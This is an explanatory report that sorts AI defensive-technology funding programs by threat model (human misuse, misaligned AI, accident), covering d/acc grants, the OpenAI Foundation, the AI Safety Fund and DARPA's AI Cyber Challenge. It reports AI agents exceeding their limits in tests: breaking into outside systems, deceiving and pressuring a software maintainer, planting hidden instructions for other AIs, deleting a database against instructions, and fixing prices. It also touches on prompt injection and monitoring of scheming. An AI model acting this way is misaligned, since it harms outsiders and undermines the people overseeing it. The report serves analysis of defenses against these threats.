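# Which threats funded defensive-technology programs are built against: human misuse or misaligned AI

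## What a threat model is and how to read one from a funding program

Defensive-technology programs are grants, prizes, contracts and company projects that pay for ways to protect society as artificial intelligence (AI) grows more capable. Governments, foundations and AI companies fund them, and the work includes software that repairs other software, biological defense, and research on institutions that rely on AI. Markets alone supply little of this protection. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, observes that individual parties tend to underinvest because the benefits are spread so widely.

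A threat model describes the opponent a defense is built against. For defensive-technology programs, that opponent may be a person who uses AI to cause harm or an AI system that acts against its developers' wishes. Money spent defending against one may or may not protect against the other. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), separates the two because their countermeasures differ so much. It lists rapid repair of flaws in critical infrastructure as a measure against misuse. For a model that its developers cannot trust, it proposes access control and monitoring, much as a company would handle a suspect employee.

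Protecting against misaligned AI can conflict with protecting against human misuse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for keeping AI in line with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. But the protections also overlap in places, since they recommend AI control, a set of methods for containing untrustworthy models, as a guard against misuse. A program's general purpose is therefore little guide to which threat it was built against. Readers have to check which threat the funder named and which one the tests included before they can count how many programs target an AI acting against human intent.

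### Three classes of threat

A threat model states who or what might cause harm, with what abilities and access, and which harm the defense is meant to prevent. Threat modeling is standard in computer security, where practitioners presume an attacker. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a risk assessment that covers the attack and defense sides of a system or a piece of data. Bengio and colleagues use the term for any effort to anticipate how an AI system could be exploited, misused "or otherwise cause harm". Their broader definition fits better here because some programs guard against plain error.

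Human misuse is harm that people do with AI as their tool, whether they are criminals, terrorists or hostile states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, describes a hacking group with apparent links to Russian espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) altered and rebuilt the code until the product no longer detected it. The case counts as human misuse because people chose the targets and wrote the workflows, even though the agents did much of the labor.

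A misaligned autonomous AI is an AI system that pursues, on its own, goals its developers and users did not intend, even when they resist. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, encountered a case in July 2026 during a hacking exercise on simulated networks. The exercise involved seven models and 122 runs, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

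The fit with the definition is imperfect. The agent was still working on the exercise, and AISI could not say how far it took its surroundings for fiction. Anthropic, assessing four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, called the conduct misaligned but narrow, since the models pursued no goal beyond the exercises in front of them and in some cases tried to stop the task. What nobody intended in these cases was the means. They count as misaligned all the same. Deceiving a stranger was an aim the agent took up without instruction, and the definition that Shah and colleagues use, an AI that knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, does not require a private long-term goal. (They read "knowingly" very broadly.)

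Accident or system failure is harm from error, over-reliance or unplanned interaction of AI systems, with no adversary. In April 2026 a coding agent wiped the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses, and caused an outage of more than 30 hours. Farrant (2026) reports in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that the agent was on a routine task and deleted the data to "fix" a problem. A reader could dispute calling this an accident, because Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent ignored instructions against destructive commands. Shah and colleagues count harm as a mistake if the system did not know that its action would cause the harm. By that test, the deletion was probably an accident.

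### Hijacked agents and colluding agents

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a database, and an AI agent that reads them may obey the attacker and work against its own user. This report counts a hijacked agent as human misuse because the harmful intent is the attacker's, even though the agent may appear misaligned. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) supports this distinction by listing attacks through hostile data and models with deliberately planted backdoors separately from uncompromised models that "otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". This category is a little wider than Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse, which covers only what the system's user does, because a hijacker is usually someone else.

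The working rule is to classify a threat by the source of the intent behind it, which is sometimes an AI. During the July 2026 incident, the Mythos 5 agent also planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up. If one of those systems had obeyed, it would have been hijacked by another AI, so the threat is misaligned autonomous AI.

Collusion is harder to place. Suppose several firms let AI agents set prices, each agent learns that undercutting the others is unprofitable, and prices rise. No person planned a cartel, and no agent disobeyed its owner. Shah and colleagues would call this a structural risk, a harm that arises from the interaction of many parties and that no change to a single one would have prevented. Unplanned interaction counts as accident or system failure, so collusion belongs in that class by default. That classification becomes doubtful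 once an agent understands what it is doing. Anthropic mentions a model, Claude Fable 5, that persuaded itself to fix prices in a business test after earlier describing the practice as unethical. AISI found that one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents discovered and used the accounts it had left behind. A program against collusion therefore moves to the misaligned class only if its funder describes agents that conceal their cooperation or defy an instruction.

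### From the call to the class

A reader can identify a program's threat model even if the funder never publishes one under that name. The first place to look is the call for proposals or the program thesis, an essay in which some funders explain their reasoning. The reader can find the sentence that describes the harm and ask who causes it. In "AI-enabled cyberattacks" it is a human attacker using AI, while in "agents that evade oversight" it is the AI itself. The answer is the named threat, meaning the threat the program is built against according to its own documents. A danger mentioned only in the background paragraphs does not count unless the funder ties some of the funded work to it.

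The tested threat comes next. It is the adversary or failure that actually appears in the trials, scoring rules and red teams (people who play the attacker). Shah and colleagues, for example, would give a red team full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might spend. This decision about the adversary's access may never appear in a funding call. Some trials have no adversary. If judges reward software for finding flaws that the organizers planted, those flaws are the tested threat.

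A program can test a different threat from the one it names without anyone noticing. The institute left the internet open during its exercise to show what the models could do in the hands of a capable human attacker, but the model itself became the adversary.

The last step is to ask whether the program provides incidental cover, meaning protection against a threat it does not name. In the July incident, for example, general security monitoring that nobody had built to watch the exercise flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and an ordinary code review stopped the malicious contribution. AISI adds that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Whether a program provides incidental cover is an engineering judgment, more open to dispute than the other two entries, and it never changes the program's class.

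The programs are classified by the rules below. The labels do not come from the funders, and a reader who disagrees with a rule can reclassify the programs.

- If the funder names one threat, the program takes that class.
- If the funder names several, the program appears under each class to which some funded work is tied, but counts once in any total of programs.
- If the funder names none, or only "AI risk", the program is unspecified. Neither the funder's reputation nor the usual uses of the technology may fill the gap.
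- If the named and tested threats differ, both entries stand.
- If the funder rewrites its documents, the latest version sets the class and the earlier one stays on record.

DARPA, the US defense research agency, funds a project called TRACTOR that translates code from the older language C into Rust to remove memory-safety flaws. Bengio and colleagues describe its target as a kind of flaw and mention no attacker. On that description alone, TRACTOR would be unspecified under the rule on silence, even if a reader could confidently guess whom a defense agency worries about.

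### An invented grant: flagging suspicious logins

Suppose a foundation pays for a tool that compares every login with the account's history. The tool adds one point for an unfamiliar device, one for an unfamiliar place and one for an unusual hour, and alerts the security staff when the total reaches two.

Suppose the intruder is a criminal with stolen login details. Such details are plentiful. Anthropic describes one operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for credentials left in the code. The criminal logs in at night from a rented server abroad, scores three points and sets off the alert. If the funding call lists credential theft and the trial replays stolen passwords, then the program names human misuse as its threat and tests against it.

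The record of a threat model should include the attacker's abilities and access as well as its class, because a hostile state and an intruder with bought passwords both count as human misuse but differ in what they can do. One Russian-linked group abused the legitimate sign-in process of cloud email services and then registered its own devices with the victim's organization. If such a group also uses a server in the right city and signs in during office hours, a detector that looks for unfamiliar devices, places and times would give it a score of zero. If a grant's call names hostile states but its trial replays only bought passwords, the entries for both would read "human misuse" even though the trial never tested the named adversary.

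The third intruder is an AI agent that the company itself runs. It has valid credentials and logs in every few minutes, day and night, from the same machine, so it scores zero. If it began copying files that nobody asked for, it would still score zero, because nothing about its logins would have changed. Catching it would require limiting what it can open and monitoring what it does after it logs in. If the foundation adds this agent to its call for proposals but the trial still replays stolen passwords, the named threat becomes misaligned autonomous AI while the tested threat remains human misuse.

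Some incidental protection remains. In one incident Anthropic assessed, Mythos 5 got into a security vendor's database using credentials leaked by a machine that had installed the model's malicious package. An AI that comes in from outside with someone else's credentials might well score two points. The protection doesn't extend to an AI that uses its own credentials.

The type of threat depends on why the agent copied the files. If a hidden instruction in an email had made it do so, the case would again be human misuse. If the agent had misread a request, it would be an accident. The login records would be identical in all three cases, so they cannot distinguish between them.

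### AI resilience and loss of control

AI resilience is the ability of society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms connected with AI. Bengio and colleagues, who define it this way under the name "resilience", give examples for cyberattacks: multi-factor authentication helps organizations resist, splitting a network into segments helps them absorb, offline backups help them recover, and incident reporting helps them adapt. The term can sound like a threat model, but it isn't one because it doesn't identify an attacker. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that resilience is always resilience to a given threat. The specific examples that Bengio and colleagues tabulate concern biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, and synthetic media and manipulation, all of which are things people do with AI.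 Only a group of general measures covers more than misuse, including human oversight designed to keep critical functions going when AI systems fail through attack, error or unexpected behavior.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: the system can undermine control, it tends to use that ability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI agents could not yet work autonomously for long enough to cause loss of control. The runs in the four incidents Anthropic assessed lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

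Loss of control could happen in more than one way. Experts most often discuss a misaligned system as the cause, but a person could also direct an AI to undermine control, or society could hand over so many decisions that control lapses without any adversary. Bengio and colleagues call the last case passive loss of control and treat it separately. In this report, a funder who writes only "loss of control" counts as naming misaligned autonomous AI, because experts discuss that cause most. If the funder describes malicious direction or over-reliance, it is classified under that threat instead.

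### The programs

The programs differ greatly in size and form. Of those in the table, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was a competition for AI systems that secure critical software. Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a program in formal verification, the machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Efforts not listed in the table include company cyber-defense projects, funds for biological defense, programs that treat the AI system itself as the threat, and grants inspired by d/acc, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's proposal to speed up technologies that favor defense and do not concentrate power. The sums come from Bengio and colleagues. The largest also covers causes other than resilience, so it overstates resilience spending.

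| Program | Funder | Country | Dates | Sum or form of award | Type of defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | DARPA | United States | 2023–2025 | Prizes | Automated software repair |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | United Kingdom | From 2024 | Research funding | Formal verification |
| Systemic safety grants | UK AI Security Institute | United Kingdom | 2025 | Up to £200,000 each, up to £4 million in total | Protection of societal systems |
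| Pledge that includes AI resilience | OpenAI Foundation | United States | 2025 | $25 billion, shared with other causes | Technical solutions for AI resilience |
| Societal Resilience Fund | Microsoft and OpenAI | United States | 2024 | $2 million | Watermarking research and public education |

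## Grants inspired by d/acc and foundation funds for AI resilience

Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc in a late 2023 essay on techno-optimism, as an alternative to both speeding up all technology and slowing all of it down. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), a follow-up about a year later, keeps both parts of the proposal, favoring defense and avoiding concentrating power.

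Some funders use the d/acc name, and others follow much the same reasoning without using it. The largest sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose AI resilience program has the same defensive aim but sets no condition about concentrated power.

### Four fields of defense

Large-scale physical defense, the first of Buterin's four fields, includes missile shields, but he puts more weight on infrastructure that keeps people alive when supply chains break. Biological defense covers disease. The two digital fields, cyber defense and information defense, differ in how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Stopping theft from a cryptocurrency wallet is cyber defense, because everyone can see that the person breaking in is a thief. Information defense includes tools for disputes where agreement is much harder, such as which of two political posts is misleading. One of Buterin's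 examples is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches a correction to a post when users from across the political spectrum approve the correction.

The fields are defined by what needs protecting, whoever the attacker is. Buterin worries about interference from private citizens, governments and "superintelligent bots", and he expects that an AI trying to take over would do it by hacking, releasing a plague or persuading people.

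d/acc differs from ordinary security work mainly in its condition about power. Buterin argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He writes that governments funded the virus research that may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. He also expects the strongest to rule where defense is hard. A system that watched everyone through wearable cameras might prevent many attacks, but it would fail the condition about power because its safety would depend on who controlled the cameras. If a government used AI to turn such a system on its own citizens, that would be human misuse under the classification rules.

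### How a grant is supposed to favor defenders

Defenses of this kind often make little money because d/acc calls for tools that anyone can copy, inspect and run. Buterin concedes that this undercuts many business models. Grants are supposed to fill the gap by paying developers to build tools and release them as open source, so that any defender can use them. Attackers can study the tools too, so a grant helps only if its tool is more useful to defenders than to attackers.

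Buterin illustrates the effect with an imagined epidemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry testers that beep when they detect the virus. The outbreak dies out because 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Buterin gives no model, but simple arithmetic shows how this could work. If filtered air has already cut the number of people each patient infects to two, and 60% of patients then infect nobody, the average falls to 0.8 (two times 0.4) and the outbreak shrinks. The response is voluntary and doesn't depend on knowing whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker.

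Choosing which tools to pay for is harder, because a committee of experts would bring back the central authority that d/acc tries to avoid. Buterin helped develop quadratic funding, in which many small donors steer a shared pool of money. In the standard formula, a project that receives donations c₁ to cₙ should get

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

One donor who gives $100 produces a total of $100, while a hundred donors who give $1 each produce a total of $10,000. In practice, the organizers scale the totals down to fit the pool. Buterin acknowledges a common complaint that such rounds become popularity contests, in which visible apps get more money than the obscure code they depend on.

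His newer scheme, deep funding, asks jurors small comparative questions, such as whether project A or project B mattered more to a given result, and by how much. It uses comparisons because people are bad at judging absolute value. In a study he cites, people offered about $80 whether it would save 2,000 birds or 200,000. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons the jurors did not make, and the final answer is the weighted combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers.

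None of these methods requires anyone to state a threat. If a crowd chooses the projects, the threat model has to come from each project's own description, and every project in a round may have a different one.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from critics in the AI safety community, who told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, leaving too little time to build all these defenses. He replied by proposing two temporary measures to slow AI down. The first is legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, possibly extended to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. The second, for use if liability proved too weak, is a control built into industrial AI hardware that could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Liability for hijacked equipment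 would also give owners a reason to pay for securing their own machines against AI intruders, without any grants.

### Funded projects and proposals

The grants closest to Buterin were meant to protect against disease. Balvi, a fund that began with a 2021 windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, predates the term d/acc. It requires grantees to make their work open source, and Buterin reports that several have still built successful businesses. Balvi has funded two vaccine projects, RaDVaC and PopVax, and EPIWATCH, which scans public data for early signs of epidemics. It has also funded cheap molecular tests, masks and research on Long Covid.

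All of this work defends against airborne disease, whatever its origin. Buterin worries about engineered viruses, but the definition of human misuse excludes viruses made without AI, and he ties none of these projects to attackers who use AI. Balvi is therefore classed as unspecified, which means that the fund names no threat connected with AI. A reader who counts every deliberate pandemic as misuse could move the vaccine and detection projects to that class.

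The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, makes security grants that are more closely related to AI. Its *Request for Proposals* doesn't use the term d/acc, but it includes both defense and decentralization. Applicants should help defense keep up with "increasingly AI-supported offense", and the institute especially welcomes decentralized infrastructure that prevents an unhealthy concentration of control. It wants to fund formal verification, privacy-preserving cryptography, AI tools that find software flaws, and computing hubs that communities or individuals own. The institute awards $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year, typically in grants of $10,000 to more than $300,000. It has announced that it is changing the program's focus and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

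An "AI-supported" attack is one in which AI helps somebody else, so the call as a whole names human misuse. Foresight gives four past projects as examples:

- A project on formal threat models studied attacks on AI systems, including inputs crafted to fool a model and attempts to defeat the watermarks that identify a model or its output. The attack comes from outside the AI, so under the rule for hijacked agents this is human misuse.
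- A training program taught professionals to secure companies' language-model services against simulated adversaries. This is human misuse for the same reason, although Foresight doesn't say who the adversaries are.
- A database of AI security incidents, with a framework for managing the risks, is unspecified, because an incident can have any cause.
- A set of hacking exercises measured what language models can do as attackers. Foresight describes the risks as "misaligned or criminal misuse", so the project goes under both misaligned autonomous AI and human misuse.

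The phrase in the last example is awkward, since misuse needs a user, but it names both threats. The exercises test only the model's ability to attack, because the testers told it to do so. Ability is only one of the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues set out. The exercises don't show whether the model would attack without being told to, unless it goes beyond its assignment, as the agents did in AISI's exercise in July 2026. Because of this one project, Foresight's program is listed under misaligned AI as well as human misuse. A reader who considers a single phrase too little evidence could remove the program from the misaligned AI category.

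Entrepreneur First, an investor that helps people start companies, has run a startup program called def/acc. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, invited its audience to the program when it interviewed Buterin. The invitation doesn't mention any specific startups or adversaries, so the program can't be classified from it and is not included in the count.

Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding to distribute money to open-source projects, has so far contributed a design. *d/acc Ecosystem* (Owocki, 2026) proposes judging defensive technologies by five tests. The first, "threat model clarity", concerns which threat the technology addresses and how severe and likely that threat is. The others concern whether the tool helps defense more than offense, how widely people can get it, whether it makes whole systems more resilient, and what it has already achieved. Owocki acknowledges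 that this would be hard, because a defense that works leaves no disaster to measure and encryption protects criminals as well as dissidents. He also writes that d/acc still needs dedicated funding streams. He mentions tools such as OpenSSL, Tor and the Signal Protocol as candidates he considers underfunded, not as a list of grantees.

The plan is still informative because Owocki sorts defensive technologies by what they defend against. His five categories cover dangers such as surveillance, manipulation, pandemics, institutional capture, supply-chain disruption and authoritarian rule. None has an AI system as the adversary. A funding round based on these categories could apply the threat model clarity test strictly and still fund no defenses against misaligned AI.

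The vocabulary of d/acc also appears in programs that do not share its politics. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* used the phrase "defensive acceleration" for a program that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, one of the company's AI models, rather than money. OpenAI decides who qualifies, whereas Buterin hoped defensive technology could do without such gatekeepers. There is still a case for gatekeeping, because a powerful biological model could also help attackers, and a tool that helps them as much as it helps defenders would fail the first half of Buterin's proposal. OpenAI's description mentions biological threats but not who would cause them, so on that basis the program counts as unspecified.

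### The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience program

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience program at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company. He set out the program's strategy in June 2026. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. That is more than 20 times what Foresight awards in a year. The Foundation expected to invest over $1 billion across several programs in the following year. Its $25 billion pledge covers resilience, life sciences and curing disease.

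In explaining the program, Zaremba says OpenAI's early team believed that making AI beneficial depended mainly on solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He still calls alignment critical but now considers it one part of a larger task, which he compares to creating the fire departments, building codes and circuit breakers that made fire and electricity safe. The program therefore covers much more than misaligned AI.

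The Foundation's threat descriptions changed between two plans. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by board chair Taylor, listed three areas in spring 2026, and Zaremba's later strategy has four.

| Area | Taylor's plan, spring 2026 | Zaremba's strategy, June 2026 | Class under the latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Natural and AI-enabled outbreaks | Malicious actors who use AI to create biological threats | Human misuse |
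| Cyber | Not included | Threats to critical systems, and new security problems from more general AI | Human misuse |
| Model safety | Unspecified safety issues | Models that break out, deceive people or pursue goals beyond their design | Misaligned autonomous AI |
| Young people | AI tools that may be unsafe or harm healthy development | Effects on human connection, learning and development | Accident or system failure |

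Biology is the area most clearly aimed at human misuse. Zaremba wants to keep expertise, equipment and materials away from malicious actors, detect outbreaks early, and improve protective equipment, indoor air and medicines. In model safety, the threat is the AI itself. The Foundation plans to support independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and alignment research. Taylor described similar work a few months earlier, in the spring, but did not mention deception or escape, so the threat in this area would have been classed as unspecified based on that text alone.

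The classification of the other two areas is easier to dispute. Zaremba doesn't name an attacker in his paragraphs on cyber-resilience, but earlier in the essay he warns that AI's ability to write code could threaten critical infrastructure "in the wrong hands". That warning applies to the cyber work because the work exists to protect critical systems. He adds that the Foundation is preparing for novel security challenges from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Those challenges could include an AI that attacks on its own initiative, but he doesn't describe one, and under the rule on silence we can't assume he means one.

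For its work on young people, the Foundation wants independent research on where AI helps children develop and where it may harm them. This work involves no adversary. The closest threat class is accident or system failure, because that class includes harm from over-reliance, though some readers may prefer to call the area unspecified.

The OpenAI Foundation has not published how it divides the money among the areas. On October 1, 2026, its home page listed no resilience grantees and gave no breakdown of the $130 million. The page's entry for the program still linked to Zaremba's essay.

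In August 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risk, announced $17.2 million from the Foundation for its detection team. If the award is part of the first $130 million, it makes up about 13% of that sum. The team looks for new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs, and it will use the grant to cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to three. The named threat is a pathogen that somebody has engineered to match nothing on the lists that conventional detection uses. SecureBio also plans to red-team the system, with its own staff and outside consultants, and to close gaps "an attacker might try to exploit". If the red team plays such an attacker, it will test the system against the named threat.

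Three AI companies had just disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during tests, and SecureBio warns that comparable abilities could soon appear in biology. It cites this as a reason for urgency but plans no work specific to an AI that acts alone, so the grant still belongs under human misuse. Sequencing would detect a pathogen regardless of who released it, so the work could plausibly also help against an AI attacker. But the grant is not evidence that the Foundation has funded work on the risks it describes from models that deceive or break out. That evidence would have to come from a published grant for model safety.

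### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, runs the AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 organizations that together received more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from the four companies and philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute managed it at first, and the Forum took over when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

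The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. The announcement gives each project's title but no description, so the classifications below are based only on the titles.

| Grantee | Subject of the project | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents | Misaligned autonomous AI | Scheming is the AI's own conduct |
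| FAR.AI | Gap between models' safety and their adversaries | Human misuse | An adversary attacks the model |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biosecurity | Human misuse | A red team stands in for an attacker |
| Nemesys Insights | Industrial control systems and human uplift | Human misuse | A person gains ability from AI |
| California Institute of Technology | Detection of proteins that mimic biological threats | Unspecified | No source of the threat |
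| SecureBio | Agents' ability to carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Unspecified | No source of intent |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Unspecified | No source of intent |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Unspecified | Could be error or defiance |
| University of Toronto | Sanctions as a way to regulate groups of agents | Unspecified | Could be error or defiance |
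| Morgan State University | Human performance in cybersecurity with and without AI | Unspecified | No threat in the title |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven experimental design | Unspecified | No threat in the title |

Only Apollo Research's project title describes an AI working against people. A scheming model hides its aims while appearing to cooperate, and a "black box" monitor has to detect it from its outward behavior alone. Three projects concern human misuse. In the Nemesys title, "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using AI, so such a study compares people with and without the tool.

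The two evaluations of agents, by SecureBio and the University of Illinois, are the hardest to classify. An agent that can carry out a dangerous task is a concern whether a criminal directs it or it acts on its own, and the titles don't indicate which. The two projects on groups of agents deal with keeping AI systems under control, which a less strict reader might count as work on misalignment. Counting those two would raise the number of projects aimed at misaligned AI from one to three, and adding the agent evaluations would raise it to five, still a minority of the 11. With any of these counts, the fund as a whole falls under both human misuse and misaligned AI.

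The Frontier Model Forum also makes grants on AI and biology outside this list. *Latest from the FMF* describes a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. It also mentions a study in a physical laboratory that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. The benchmark's prompts imitate a user asking a model for dangerous help, so it addresses human misuse. The answers could also show what an AI acting alone would know about such weapons, but the benchmark gives the model no opportunity to act.

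## Automated software repair: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and company cyber-defense programs

Many intruders get into computers through software flaws, and repairing a flaw shuts out everyone who would have used it. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid teams to automate that repair. The contest ran from 2023 to 2025 and tested cyber reasoning systems, which find, demonstrate and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA partnered on the contest with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for advanced health research.

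Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later. Each finalist received $2 million to develop its system further, and the winner won another $4 million. DARPA (2024) required finalists to release their systems as open source, so that anyone can read, run and change the code. The target programs were also open source. Volunteers maintain many of these programs, although hospitals, banks and utilities depend on them.

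### One flaw from discovery to repair

One of the flaws the organizers planted in the final was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that handles compressed files. *SoK*, a systematic analysis of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), describes why the flaw was hard to find and how to repair it. In simplified form, the library had to clean file paths so that nobody could use "../", which means "go up one folder", to reach files outside the permitted area. The flawed code cleaned the path before decoding it, so an attacker could disguise the dots and slash with the percent codes used in web addresses, and decoding would then restore the dangerous path.

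A cyber reasoning system would handle the flaw in five steps:

1. **The code arrives.** The organizers used GitHub, a site where developers share code, to simulate the work of real software projects. When a simulated developer merged a change, each system received the source code, the change and a harness, a small program that feeds test data to the code.
2. **The system searches for a crash.** One method is fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Random alterations rarely produce a correctly encoded path, and a fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran for up to six hours at a time never found this flaw. A language model can read the code, work out the encoding and write a short script that produces the right input.
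3. **The system demonstrates the flaw.** It runs the input through the harness. Checks inside the test version of the program, called sanitizers, halt it when it does something forbidden, such as opening a file outside the permitted folder. An input that reliably causes such a crash is a "proof of vulnerability".
4. **The system writes a patch.** Language-model agents trace the crash back to its cause. Here the repair is to reverse the order, so that the library decodes the path and then cleans it.
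5. **The system checks the patch.** It rebuilds the program, runs the proof again to see whether the crash is gone, and runs the project's own tests to see whether everything else still works. If a check fails, the agent tries again and uses the failure as a clue.

The rules prohibited human help during the final, which lasted about 143 hours. The systems had to examine new changes, search entire codebases, and judge whether bug reports from the organizers were true. Five of the 13 reports were false.

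### What the scoring rules rewarded

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams earned up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability, up to 6 for a working patch, and up to 1 for a correct verdict on a bug report. They could also bundle a proof with the patch for the same vulnerability. A correct bundle added half the combined value of the proof and patch, and an incorrect one lowered the team's score.

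Points for proofs, patches and verdicts shrank as the deadline approached, down to half their full value:

time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)

A second multiplier reduced a team's score on a challenge if many of its submissions were wrong. With r as the share of submissions that were accurate, it was

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Suppose a system has six hours to examine the change to Commons Compress. It submits a proof after 90 minutes, when the time multiplier is 0.875, and earns 1.75 points. It submits a patch after three hours and earns 4.5 points. Bundling the two adds about 3.1, for a total of about 9.4. If half of the system's submissions on that challenge were inaccurate, the accuracy multiplier would be about 0.94 and the total about 8.8.

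The rules therefore rewarded repair much more than discovery, and they were lenient about mistakes. Zhang and colleagues explain the leniency as a way to encourage experiments while discouraging spam. The test for an individual patch was stricter. The patch had to stop every known proof of the flaw, including those from rival teams and the organizers, and the program still had to pass its functional tests. DARPA also ruled out patches that merely hide a problem. For example, if a program released the same memory twice, a team could not simply delete every instruction that releases memory.

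### Results and conflicting counts

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. A patch took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15.

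DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. This differs from the cost per repaired flaw because Carney, the program manager, counts any single proof, patch, verdict or bundle as a success in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, his presentation of the results. He puts total spending on computing and language models at $359,000, which comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that the systems patched. That figure overstates the cost of a repair, because it includes all the searching and the work of seven teams that often repaired the same flaw.

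Several basic figures differ between published accounts. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that finished second, gives different numbers from DARPA. So does *Hack to the Future*, which Woeste wrote for a nonprofit that helped report the real flaws to the software's maintainers.

| Quantity | Published figures | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 70 or 63 | DARPA first announced 70 and later corrected the number to 63. This raised the share found from 77% to 86% and the share patched from 61% to 68%. |
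| Challenges | 63, 53 or 48 | DARPA's announcement has "63 challenges", but 63 is the number of planted flaws. Carney counts 53 challenges. Five of them had no harness and earned no points, which leaves the 48 that Trail of Bits counts. |
| Code repositories | 28, 24 or 23 | Carney's 28 appears to include four that occurred only in unscored challenges. Zhang and colleagues list the other 24. Trail of Bits has 23, for no obvious reason. |
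| Real flaws | 18, 25 or 27 | DARPA's 18 dates from the announcement of the winners. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. Woeste counts 27 candidates that engineers managed to reproduce. |

By the corrected count, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws in 48 scored challenges. Eight of those challenges had no planted flaw and tested only whether the systems would find real ones.

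### Why the winner won, and what the systems got wrong

Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits scored 219.4 and Theori scored 210.7. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the winner's lead to reliability. Both rivals were competitive early on, but their systems stopped working partway through the final, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, earned the second-highest score for proving that flaws existed, but lost most of its chance at repair points because of a bug in the software that submitted its patches.

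Trail of Bits beat Theori to second place because of accuracy. Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy multiplier and finished 8.7 points behind, so it won $1.5 million less in prize money.

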